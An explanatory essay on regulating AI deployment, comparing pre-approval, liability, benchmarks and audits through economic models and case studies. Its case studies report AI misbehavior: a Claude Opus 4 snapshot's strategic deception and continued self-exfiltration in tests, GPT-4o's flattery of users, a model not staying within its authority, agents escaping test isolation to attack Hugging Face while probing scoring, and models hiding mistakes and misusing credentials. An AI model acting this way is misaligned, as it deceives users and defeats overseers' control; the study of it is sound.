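The best mix of tools depends on how much the product benefits outsiders. If it benefits them little, a company under authorisation alone keeps testing for too long, because it would earn the full reward from a good product and wouldn't be liable for the harm from a bad one. The regulator should then set the approval and withdrawal cut-offs at the levels best for society, and add some liability to discourage hopeless projects.

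If outsiders benefit a lot, the company instead gives up too soon. Liability would make this worse, so the regulator should drop it. Approval alone must then prevent a premature release, which is why the mix relies more on approval as the benefits to outsiders grow.

Approval should also be lenient in this case. Suppose that testing a product costs $60 million and the company would earn $100 million from an approved one. If a strict regulator would approve it half the time, the company expects to earn $50 million and doesn't test it. If a slightly lower bar raises the chance of approval to 70 percent, the company expects to earn $70 million and goes ahead. The regulator approves a few more bad products than it would like, but also good ones that nobody would otherwise have tested. "Lenient" here means easier than the standard society would choose if it could also decide how much testing took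 place, not necessarily easier than the standard regulators use now.

Henry and colleagues think their results fit what governments do. Most consumer products need little approval, and their makers face lawsuits. Aircraft need certification, which the researchers regard as fairly lenient, and manufacturers also face substantial liability. New drugs, which the researchers rank highest for benefits to others, go through long clinical trials, and their makers face liability less often. Henry and colleagues also use their model to explain why governments sped up approval of COVID-19 vaccines and protected the makers from lawsuits.

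The pattern is suggestive, but other differences between these products could explain it. Calling the regulator in the aircraft example "lenient" could also mislead. The paper cites the FAA's practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers, which contributed to the failure over the Boeing 737 MAX. A lenient regulator in the model knows how weak the evidence is and approves anyway, whereas a regulator that has delegated too much may not know.

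The argument for leniency seems weak for the largest AI developers. Even if safety testing cost several million dollars, that would be tiny compared with what Tidewater earns from a new model, so the company hardly needs a lower standard to persuade it to test. The argument is stronger for a small company building a defensive tool that would protect many people but earn little.

### When the developer is too optimistic

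Henry and colleagues assume that the company and the regulator interpret the evidence in the same way, but AI experts clearly don't. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give the example of two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun dismissed such fears as overblown. The paper examines what a regulator should do if the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society and nobody can observe how optimistic the developer is.

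The economic model has one developer, N households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell its AI model to everyone or run a trial with a limited group, which may produce evidence about how harmful the AI model is. In the second period, the developer either sells the AI model to everyone or withdraws it. Each user does some damage to everybody else, for instance by making fraud easier, so total damage grows with the number of users.

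Let b be what a user gains from the model after subtracting any harm to that user. Let x be the damage that society expects each additional user to do to each person. The developer suffers this damage too, so there are N + 1 people to count. Ignoring for now what a trial might teach, society should release the model if

b ≥ (N + 1)x

An unregulated developer charges each user b, the most the user would pay, and considers only the damage to itself. It therefore releases the model if b is at least its own estimate of x. A developer that must also compensate the households for all their damage releases the model if b is at least N + 1 times that estimate.

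Full liability therefore leads to the right decision when beliefs are shared, because the developer collects the entire benefit and bears the entire harm. The company in Henry and colleagues' model is in the same position when its product benefits only its customers. If beliefs differ, the developer still weighs the entire benefit against the entire harm, but it uses a wrong estimate.

Suppose there are 99 households and each user gains 1. Society counts 100 people, so it should release the model only if x is at most 0.01.

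| Who decides | Cost it expects from each user | Releases if society's estimate of x is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 100x | 0.01 |
| Unregulated developer that shares society's beliefs | x | 1 |
| Fully liable developer that shares society's beliefs | 100x | 0.01 |
| Fully liable developer that expects one fifth of the damage | 20x | 0.05 |

If society's estimate is 0.03, it expects each user to gain 1 and cause 3 of damage, a net loss of 2. The optimistic developer expects only 0.6 of damage per user, so it releases the model, believing it can pay for all the damage and still make a profit.

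A regulator that knew the developer's beliefs could correct for them by charging five times the damage. The optimistic developer would then release the model only if x was at most about 0.01. But under the same charge, a developer that shared society's beliefs would hold back any model with an x above about 0.002, including many that society would want released. The regulator can't ask developers what they believe, because each would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

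### Testing first, then approval or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator use its own estimate of the expected damage, so that it doesn't have to find out what the developer believes. If the estimate is low enough, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise it limits the developer to a trial of a set size, then looks at the results and either approves the model or orders its withdrawal.

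To see why a trial helps, suppose that society's estimate of 0.03 averages a one-in-three chance that x is 0.09 and a two-in-three chance that the model does practically no damage. Suppose also that a trial with five users would reveal which is true, and that the two periods are equally long.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
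| Release to everyone, withdraw if harmful | −198 | +66 | −132 |
| Five-user trial, then approve or withdraw | −10 | +66 | +56 |
| Release to everyone with no way back | −198 | −198 | −396 |

The trial causes an expected loss of 10, because each of the five users causes expected net damage of 2. In return, society gets a two-in-three chance of a harmless model worth 99 in the second period. A fully liable developer with society's beliefs would also choose a trial. The optimistic developer would release the model to everyone at once, and society would lose 132 instead of gaining 56.

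Some developers run trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, and recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. But in the worked example, an unregulated developer prefers a trial only if x is above 1, which is 100 times society's threshold. The gap is probably smaller for real companies, because they also worry about their reputation. Still, a few voluntary trials don't show that developers run them often enough.

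The regulator could charge the developer in advance for the damage that society expects, instead of waiting for the damage to happen. The final decision is then very close to right, because the charge is based on society's estimate, not the developer's. The charge works less well for the trial. If a larger trial is more likely to reveal the truth, the optimistic developer wants one that is too large, because it is overconfident that the results will be good. For example, if the developer must quadruple the number of users to double its chance of learning anything, it would choose a trial about twice as large as society would, unless a smaller one was already certain to reveal the truth.

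The advantage of approval over penalties is therefore limited. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could produce the same result as their approval policy if it took all the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from what the regulator wanted. In practice, such a tax would be a performance benchmark with a very large fine. For instance, a developer might lose everything it earns from a model if it sells to more than five users before the trial results are in. Even a very optimistic developer would obey, since it would know how many users it had. Approval works in the model because the decision rests on the regulator's estimate of the harm, and the same can be true of a benchmark if the regulator sets it and almost always catches violations.

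Users may also overlook harm to themselves, for example if they come to depend on a chatbot that weakens their skills. Suppose a model gives each user 1.5 of benefit and 0.5 of unnoticed harm. The true gain is still 1, but users will pay 1.5. A developer that is liable only for harm to others would then release the model if x was at most 0.015, even if it shared society's beliefs. Combining a trial with approval still works, because the regulator can count the harm that users miss.

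### Why the 2023 version favoured liability

In the paper's first version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that regulatory approval was not enough, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome without requiring developers to get permission to release. Three differences between the versions seem to explain the reversal.

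The developer in the 2023 version decides how novel its model will be. More novel models are more useful, but their effects are harder to predict. Suppose that Tidewater can build either a more novel model worth 1 to each user, with an x of 0.008, or a less novel one worth 0.9, with an x of 0.001. Both would win approval, because each is worth more than the damage it does. The less novel one is better for society, with a net gain of 0.8 per user instead of 0.2. But if Tidewater doesn't have to pay for the damage, it will build the more novel one, which earns it more. Approval stops models that do more harm than good but, unlike liability, gives the developer no reason to make an acceptable model safer.

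The 2023 version also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the harm, which removes the main weakness of liability.

Finally, the paper assumes that trials reveal the harm completely. This matters because the law limits what a developer can lose, which the paper represents by capping payments at the developer's revenue. If a trial shows that each user will certainly cause 3 units of damage to others, a developer that earns 1 unit per user knows it will lose all its revenue, so it withdraws the model. If the trial instead leaves a 10 percent chance of 30 units of damage per user and a 90 percent chance of none, the average damage is still 3, but because of the cap the developer expects to pay only about 0.1 per user and keeps selling. Combining testing with capped liability therefore depends on very good tests.

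| Version | Beliefs about the harm | Who chooses how novel the model is | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Shared | The developer | Unlimited liability is best; with limited liability, mandatory testing plus liability comes close |
| September 2024 | Can differ | The developer | Testing plus approval is the practical choice, but not ideal |
| March 2025 | Developer is more optimistic, and its beliefs are private | Nobody; the model already exists | Testing plus approval is best |
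| May 2026 | As in 2025 | Nobody; the model already exists | As in 2025, with more attention to when liability works well |

The 2024 revision is useful because it changes the assumed beliefs but still lets developers choose how novel their models are. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that liability was no longer practical, and that approval was still imperfect because developers could build models that were too risky. The regulator could threaten to reject every model except the one with the ideal level of novelty. But Tidewater would know that the regulator would be tempted to approve the bold model once it was built, because society would be better off with it than with nothing.

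In the March 2025 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) start with an AI model that the developer has already designed, and testing plus approval now achieves the best possible outcome. Liability fell in the ranking because of the disagreement about risk, while approval seems to have risen to the top because the developer no longer chooses how novel the model is.

The earlier problem remains in practice because frontier developers choose what to build. The later versions are therefore a good argument for having a regulator approve or reject a finished model, but a weaker one for abolishing liability after approval. A developer that must still pay for damage after approval has a reason to build the safer model, even if it underestimates how much it will pay.

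In the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues write that liability performs well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. They favor testing and approval when disagreement is large, developers' beliefs are private, and harm is hard to measure or trace, or larger than developers can pay for. Most of the conditions for testing and approval seem to describe severe cyber or biological risks, while the conditions for liability fit ordinary mistakes better.

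### If the regulator is wrong

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs. This is a reasonable way to study an overconfident developer, but it assumes that regulators judge AI risks better than developers do, so the model can't be used as evidence that they do. If x was really 0.006, as the developer in the worked example believed, rather than 0.03, as the regulator believed, a full release would have been good for society from the start.

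A short trial does fairly well even then. Suppose the chance of a harmful model is one in 15, as the developer believes, rather than one in three, as the regulator believes. Requiring the five-user trial would leave society about 38 worse off than an immediate release. If the regulator is right, the same requirement would leave society 188 better off. The trial is therefore worth requiring if the regulator's estimate has more than a one-in-six chance of being correct.

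These figures depend on the invented example, but the reason behind them is more general. Wrongly holding back a model for one trial can do much less harm than wrongly releasing it to everyone. The balance changes if the regulator keeps demanding more trials or misreads good results, or if the trial lasts for much of the model's useful life. The 2023 version called mandatory trials nearly ideal in practice because testing usually takes a small fraction of the time a product is in use, but frontier developers may replace a model within months.

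An approval regime also depends on the regulator's independence. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that powerful companies may capture their regulators. If the regulator in the example accepted the developer's estimates, it would approve models with an x of up to 0.05, as the optimistic developer would under full liability. The same models would be wrongly released, and victims would get no compensation unless the law also kept liability. The evidence from drugs and aircraft, where deadlines and delegation may have weakened reviews, gives this worry some practical basis.

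The model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li in which competition makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from companies. An established company already profits from the existing technology, so it may share the regulator's dislike of a risky new one. But a newcomer wants approval whether or not the new technology is good for society.

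### Trials that reveal too little

If a trial provides no new information, the regulator keeps its original estimate. In the worked example this is 0.03, so the regulator would have to withdraw the model even though there was still a two-in-three chance that it was harmless. Requiring approval would then amount to banning any model that might be harmful. Pressure to avoid this could lead the regulator to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, which would be worse if the trial was too small to find the problem.

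A small trial, like a small test, will usually miss rare failures. Its results also depend on who the users are. A trial with forty security firms could show whether Marlin helps defenders, but it might not show what criminals would do with it, because criminals are not among the testers.

Guerreiro and colleagues allow for some of this. In their model, trials can fail to produce evidence, short-run effects can differ from long-run ones, and some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial. But they assume that damage grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. That is plausible for a chatbot that spreads misinformation, but much less so for a model that can help design a pathogen, because one malicious tester could do most of the damage. For such a model, the regulator would want evidence from laboratory tests before allowing even a small trial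 with outside users.

### If nobody can reverse the release

The value of learning after release depends on whether society can act on what it learns. Guerreiro and colleagues describe two other models that illustrate this. In the first, by Joshua Gans, society learns about the harms of AI by using it, so faster adoption can make sense if society can later change course. In the second, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not it uses the technology, so it has a reason to wait.

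Henry and colleagues' case for leniency also depends on the regulator's power to withdraw a product. The regulator can accept weaker evidence before release partly because it expects to learn more afterwards and can still remove the product. Their model would therefore give little support to lenient approval of releasing model weights, which can't be recalled once published.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period no longer matters. The regulator then allows the release only if its current estimate of the damage is low enough. In the worked example, the regulator would reject the model with an estimated x of 0.03, because releasing it irreversibly to everyone has an expected cost of 396.

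Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer could first run a trial on its own computers, where it can still switch the model off, and then ask for approval to publish. This would keep much of the value of a trial, though the regulator would also need to know how the model behaves without its safeguards, since users could remove them after publication.

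## Which serious errors each arrangement catches

The dangers of deployment differ in when someone could first notice them and who could do so. These differences largely determine whether a benchmark arrangement can catch the serious errors that a competent reviewer would have caught. Economic models of deployment usually leave out these differences and treat danger as one quantity that evidence gradually reveals.

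The table sorts errors by where the evidence is. It assumes that the reviewer acts at public release and that auditors usually arrive later.

| Where the evidence is | Reviewer with a veto | Benchmark | Fine or liability | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own test results | Can refuse approval | Works if a limit covers the danger | Deters release if the expected penalty exceeds the gain | Confirms the results, often after release |
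| Within reach before release, but nobody has run the test | Can ask for the test | No limit applies | Gives the developer a reason to look | Can find the gap in the test plan |
| Only in public use | Can do little except require a small trial first | Can fix the point at which the developer must withdraw the model | Encourages monitoring and quick withdrawal | Can shorten the time that a flawed model stays in use |
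| In training, testing or internal use | Arrives too late | Can limit what the developer does internally | Works if the law penalises harm from internal use | Often the only outside check |
| Out of the overseer's sight | Sees a misleading file, or none | The developer appears to comply | Weak, because detection is unlikely | Depends on how much the auditor can see |

### Dangers that the developer has measured

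Benchmarks come closest to replacing a reviewer when the developer already has a bad test result. If Tidewater tests Marlin in long conversations and finds a failure rate of 6 in 1,000, it knows it has exceeded a limit of 1 in 1,000. A reviewer with the same result could add little except the power to refuse deployment. That power matters if Tidewater would rather risk the fine, if nobody has set a limit for the danger, or if people can reasonably disagree about what the result means.

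Such a disagreement arose over Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, explains that the company hired Apollo Research to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo tested an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through development, and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe through such deception, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

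Anthropic had already noticed similar behavior. It thought the main cause was that the snapshot followed harmful instructions too readily, which it had not yet addressed when Apollo ran its tests. It also noted that most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the final model when it released it. It relied on similar scenarios of its own, which suggested that the final model behaved roughly like models already in use.

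A reviewer with a veto could have insisted that Apollo repeat its tests on the final model. That would have been sensible, since the FAA's failure to examine the final version of the Boeing 737 MAX's software contributed to two crashes. But a benchmark arrangement could include the same requirement by accepting only results for the version the developer will release. The case therefore supports a rule about which version to test more than a veto.

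It also can't show that outside reviewers catch what developers miss, because Anthropic had found the problem itself. It doesn't show that the release was an error either. A retest might have confirmed Anthropic's view, and nobody knows what Apollo would have advised about the final model.

Anthropic released the model with another problem it knew it had not solved. In tests, once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic had added specific training against this only very late. It judged its security good enough to stop a model of that ability, and a reviewer might have agreed or asked for more training. A limit fixed in advance would have settled the question, but Anthropic had never before assessed a model's tendency to misbehave in such detail, so there was little experience to base one on.

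OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the benchmark arrangement, because OpenAI held the model back even though it needed no one's permission to release it. The company had planned a public release in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authority.

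But outsiders can't tell why OpenAI made this decision. It came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, when officials and journalists were watching the company closely. Fear of a penalty or another embarrassing incident could explain it, and so could ordinary caution. Without the test results, outsiders also can't rule out that holding the model back was a mistake. And shelving a public release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

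### Dangers that nobody measured

A reviewer has the clearest advantage when a test could have revealed the danger before release but nobody ran it. No benchmark applies to a danger that nobody measures. Liability gives developers a reason to look for unknown dangers only if they expect victims to sue successfully. A reviewer can ask for another test, as the hypothetical reviewers of Marlin did when they noticed that every request was a single message.

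OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of a danger that nobody measured. The update made the model so eager to please that it reinforced users' anger and doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks. The model did well in standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its release checks tested for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had reacted well.

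A reviewer who saw only the test scores would probably have approved the update too. One who also interviewed the uneasy testers might have asked for a test of flattery, which OpenAI could probably have produced fairly quickly because its researchers were already studying related problems. An auditor who read the test plan in advance could also have noticed that this test was missing, but OpenAI could have ignored the auditor, whereas it would have needed the reviewer's approval.

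However, the update might never have reached a reviewer. OpenAI thought it was fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A rule requiring approval only for new models would have let it through. Each update combines many small adjustments, and OpenAI believes that changes which looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together.

Ordinary commercial incentives made the problem worse because users enjoyed the flattery. One of the new training signals rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A regulator that measured safety by customer satisfaction would have made the same mistake.

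OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the measured results look good. This gives its managers some of the discretion that a reviewer has. The promise works only if they use that discretion when a launch is popular with users, which they failed to do in April 2025.

The case is limited evidence for pre-approval. The account is OpenAI's own and doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed, so nobody has shown that this was a serious error in the sense used here. Hindsight may also make the testers' doubts look more informative than they were. Testers may have had similar doubts about many harmless updates, and a reviewer who refused every model that felt slightly off would cause many wrong holds.

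### Dangers that appear only in use

Dangers that no test could have revealed are not a reason to prefer a reviewer, because a reviewer could miss them too. For example, OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A reviewer could have rightly approved GPT-4o on the evidence available at its launch in May 2024 without foreseeing this change.

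Under either arrangement, an overseer can require a small trial before full release. But OpenAI ran a trial of the flattering update, and the results made the company more confident. A trial reveals a danger only if someone measures the right thing, and people may not notice that flattery is bad for them.

After release, the speed at which someone notices the danger and withdraws the model matters most. OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. That is quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a very large number may have used the flawed version.

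OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because ordinary users could see it. But a hacker who gets useful attack code from a model has no reason to report it. Outside researchers can find some flaws like this, as Amazon's did with Claude Fable 5, but otherwise the first sign may be a successful attack.

Incentives and audits can be most useful after release. Liability gives a developer a reason to monitor its model and withdraw it early. An auditor can check that the monitoring works, and a benchmark can set the point at which the developer must act. An agency that only approves releases would have none of these tools.

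### Harm before any release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. A reviewer who acts only at public release would not have been involved, because the company was not seeking approval for a release. An agency like the one in *Certified Safe*, whose authorisation is required for training, could have imposed safeguards beforehand.

Pre-approval might even make such accidents more common. To judge how dangerous a model is, a reviewer will ask for thorough tests of its hacking ability, often with safeguards switched off. If the developer has not isolated the test properly, a more thorough test gives the model more opportunity to do harm outside it. The overseer therefore has to regulate the tests as well as the release.

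A prescriptive rule may work better here than a performance benchmark. For instance, the overseer could require that a model under test have no route to the internet. An auditor can check compliance by trying to get out of the test environment before the developer runs a model in it. The overseer could also fine a developer for poor isolation before any harm occurs.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It is worrying that the company with the most information about the agents took a week after the attack ended to connect them with it. Any penalty that depends on a developer reporting its own accidents will fail if the developer doesn't know about them.

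METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026), published in late August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. Such findings from an audit after the fact can help every developer design safer tests, but these came six weeks too late to help Hugging Face.

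The legal consequences have also come slowly. California sued OpenAI in November, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). The state wants a court to order the company to develop and test its models safely and to pay for its alleged violations of the law. If California wins, other developers will have more reason to be careful with unreleased models. Meanwhile, OpenAI has set up a formal process for investigating and publishing unexpected or concerning behavior by its models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). That should help outsiders learn about accidents, although OpenAI decides which behavior is concerning.

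The attack doesn't show that an earlier audit would have found the weak isolation, because an auditor might have made the same assumptions as OpenAI's engineers. It also doesn't show how common such accidents are. This one became public because the victim noticed it, and a less watchful victim might have missed it.

### Deployments that the overseer never sees

A dishonest developer can mislead a reviewer or not apply for approval. Volkswagen deceived a regulator that set a precise emissions limit and could refuse approval, so concealment can defeat either arrangement.

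Microsoft and OpenAI had a small private version of pre-approval called the Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels at which the board would review a model before its first release or its use in another product. The companies' staff prepared detailed records for each review, and the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. The board was not an overseer in the full sense, since it belonged to the companies it checked.

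In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times*, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the new version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to prevent a wider release.

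Microsoft denied this. A spokesman said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, says that OpenAI's chief executive failed to tell the company's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. It also says he told them that the joint board had approved three controversial improvements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. In April 2026, after more than 100 interviews, the *New Yorker* repeated the claim about India. It added that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

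If these accounts are right, the veto failed because Microsoft didn't ask for approval and suffered no penalty for going ahead, so better reviewers would not have helped. An auditor could have found the unapproved deployment in an afternoon by comparing a list of approvals with the models running on Microsoft's servers, but would have needed access to those servers.

The test was not well hidden from the public either. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the November 2022 test had already shown problems like the ones that later embarrassed Microsoft. An overseer that followed users' complaints might have asked questions months earlier.

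The story is weak evidence about government licensing, because a company that ignores a joint committee may still obey a law with heavy penalties. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, Microsoft disputes the central fact, and nothing suggests that the test did serious harm.

### What a second screener adds

Pre-approval adds a second decision-maker after the developer. As the example of two reviewers in the first section showed, requiring both to agree reduces wrong releases but increases wrong holds. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, work out when this is worthwhile. If two screeners make independent mistakes and each accepts a given project with probability p, both accept it with probability p², and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The difference between the two is

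2p(1 − p)

which is the probability that the screeners disagree. The choice of rule therefore matters only when the reviews are mixed. Requiring both to agree is better if the projects with mixed reviews would, on average, do more harm than good.

The same test works when the developer and the reviewer make different numbers of mistakes. Suppose that developers finish 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. The developers stop 8 of the 10 and wrongly hold back 10 of the 90 sound models, which leaves 2 dangerous and 80 sound models for the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 30 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10 percent of the sound ones, it prevents 1.4 wrong releases and causes 8 wrong holds. Compared with no further check, the reviewer is worthwhile if a wrong release does more than about six times as much harm as a wrong hold.

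Each screener may also change its behavior because of the other. In the Sah and Stiglitz model, two screeners who must both agree each apply a more lenient standard than a screener whose acceptance is final. This is reasonable in the model because each knows the other also checks, and both want the same result. A developer wants profits as well as safety, so it might relax its standard more than it should. Carpenter and Ezell, however, expect the need for approval to make the developer test more. Both effects seem plausible, and no study has measured which is larger for AI.

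Each check also has a cost, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh against the benefits of more evaluation in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. Even an overseer worried mainly about catastrophes should therefore not keep adding reviewers indefinitely.

### A worked comparison

The realistic alternative to a reviewer is a set of incentives and audits, which can be compared with pre-approval using the same 10 dangerous models. Under pre-approval, the developers stop 8 and the reviewer misses 30 percent of the remaining 2, so an average of 0.6 dangerous models reach the public, or 6 in every 100.

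Suppose that under the benchmark arrangement, fines and liability lead developers to stop 9 dangerous models instead of 8, leaving one. Auditors have an 80 percent chance of examining that model and, if they do, a 70 percent chance of detecting the danger. On average, they catch 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 models, but only after release, and the other 0.44 stay in use.

| | Pre-approval | Benchmark arrangement |
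|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that developers stop | 8 | 9 |
| Dangerous models that the reviewer stops | 1.4 | None |
| Dangerous models that auditors catch after release | None | 0.56 |
| Dangerous models that nobody catches | 0.6 | 0.44 |

The benchmark arrangement leaves fewer dangerous models in use but releases more of them. Let s be the share of a model's full harm that occurs before auditors catch it. The benchmark arrangement does less harm if

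0.44 + 0.56s < 0.6

so s must be below about 29 percent. If the harm builds up steadily over a year, the auditors and the overseer have about three and a half months to find the danger and withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about five days. It had been issuing a major update roughly every ten weeks, so the flawed version was in use for perhaps 7 percent of its expected life. An annual audit would be much slower. If it came halfway through the year on average, s would be 50 percent and the total harm 0.72, a fifth more than under pre-approval.

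If the developer publishes the weights, s is close to 100 percent, because withdrawal no longer works. The harm under the benchmark arrangement then equals that of one full dangerous release, compared with 0.6 of one under pre-approval. The same is true of a danger that does all its damage in the first few days.

The result is very sensitive to what the developers do, as the following variations show.

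| Change to the example | Harm under pre-approval | Benchmark arrangement does less harm if s is |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 | Below 29 percent |
| Fines and liability have no effect, so developers still stop only 8 | 0.6 | Never low enough |
| Fines and liability lead developers to stop 9.5 | 0.6 | At any level |
| Developers rely on the reviewer and stop only 7 before review | 0.9 | Below 82 percent |
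| Developers test more to win approval and stop 8.5 before review | 0.45 | Below 2 percent |

Audits alone don't make the benchmark arrangement better than pre-approval in this example. If incentives have no effect, auditors miss 0.88 dangerous models on average, more than the 0.6 that the reviewer misses. But very effective incentives would make the benchmark arrangement better than pre-approval even if every audit came too late. The small maximum fines in California and New York are therefore a bigger problem for the benchmark approach than the shortage of auditors.

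The example favors benchmarks by assuming that nobody ever catches the models that the reviewer misses, though a real agency could keep watching them. But it also favors pre-approval by including only models that developers submit for release. A reviewer at the release stage would catch none of the dangers that arise in testing or in a deployment that the developer conceals.

### When the reviewer shares the developer's blind spots

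Sah and Stiglitz assume that the two screeners' errors are independent. This is unlikely for AI, where testers read the same research, use many of the same test suites and have often worked for the same companies. A reviewer who had not thought to test for flattery would have been no better than OpenAI at finding it.

The developers failed to recognise the 2 dangerous models that reach the reviewer, so these are probably harder to recognise than the other 8. A reviewer who would miss 3 of all 10 might miss 2 of the 8 that the developers caught and 1 of the 2 that they did not. The reviewer would then miss 50 percent of the dangerous models that reach them, and pre-approval would release 1 instead of 0.6. The benchmark arrangement in the original example also releases 1, so it would do less harm if the auditors' late catches prevented any.

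But the same blind spots also weaken the benchmark arrangement. A larger fine doesn't help developers find a danger they can't imagine. If incentives raised the number of dangerous models developers caught only from 8 to 8.5, and auditors detected the danger in 50 percent of the cases they examined instead of 70, developers would release 1.5 dangerous models and auditors would catch 0.6 of one late. The benchmark arrangement would then do less harm than the weakened reviewer only if s were below about 17 percent.

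Auditors have an advantage over the reviewer because they can study what happened after the release. Users' complaints and unusual patterns of use may point to a danger that nobody had imagined. This helps most with dangers that start small, since the evidence comes too late if the first sign is a catastrophe.

An overseer can reduce shared blind spots by choosing reviewers and auditors who work differently from the developer. Anthropic hired Apollo for this reason, and Apollo's findings largely matched Anthropic's. The agreement is reassuring if the two would have made different mistakes, but if their methods were similar, both could have missed the same thing.

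### Counting the wrong holds

The comparison so far counts only dangerous models. Under pre-approval, the developers wrongly held back 10 sound models and the reviewer another 8, for a total of 18. Under the benchmark arrangement, fines and liability make developers more cautious about sound models too. Suppose they wrongly hold back 15 and auditors mistakenly have 1 more withdrawn. The total is then 16, only 2 fewer than under pre-approval.

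Waiting for approval adds much more harm. The reviewer eventually approves 72 sound models, and if each waits a month, the public loses 72 months of use. If a typical wrong hold lasts six months, that loss is equivalent to 12 more wrong holds, which brings the total harm from pre-approval to the equivalent of 14 extra wrong holds. Developers could reduce the delay by scheduling the review alongside their own final tests.

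Whether these holds are worthwhile depends on how much harm the auditors' late catches would have prevented. If s is 20 percent, the benchmark arrangement leads to less harm from dangerous models and fewer wrong holds, so pre-approval has no advantage. If s is 50 percent, pre-approval prevents harm equal to 0.12 of a full dangerous release, which justifies the extra holds if one such release does more harm than about 117 six-month holds. For published weights, where s is 100 percent, pre-approval prevents harm equal to 0.4 of a full release, and the threshold falls to 35 holds.

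Suppose that holding back a sound model for six months costs society $100 million. Pre-approval would then be worthwhile if a dangerous release would cost more than about $12 billion for a model kept on the developer's servers, or more than $3.5 billion for one with published weights. Losses of that size are plausible for a model that can help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid, but not for one that occasionally gives bad financial advice. Both thresholds would be lower if the overseer could identify the models most likely to be dangerous and delay only those.

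## Designs that combine approval with benchmarks and audits

An overseer could let most releases go ahead under benchmarks and individually review only those most likely to do serious harm. This would avoid much of the delay that makes pre-approval burdensome. Several proposals attempt something like this, but they differ on who should check developers and whether passing the check should protect them from lawsuits.

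### Private checkers with public goals

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, described an early design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would decide what results AI companies must achieve, and each company would have to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. Hadfield and Clark hoped that a market for regulation would attract the money and talent that government agencies lack.

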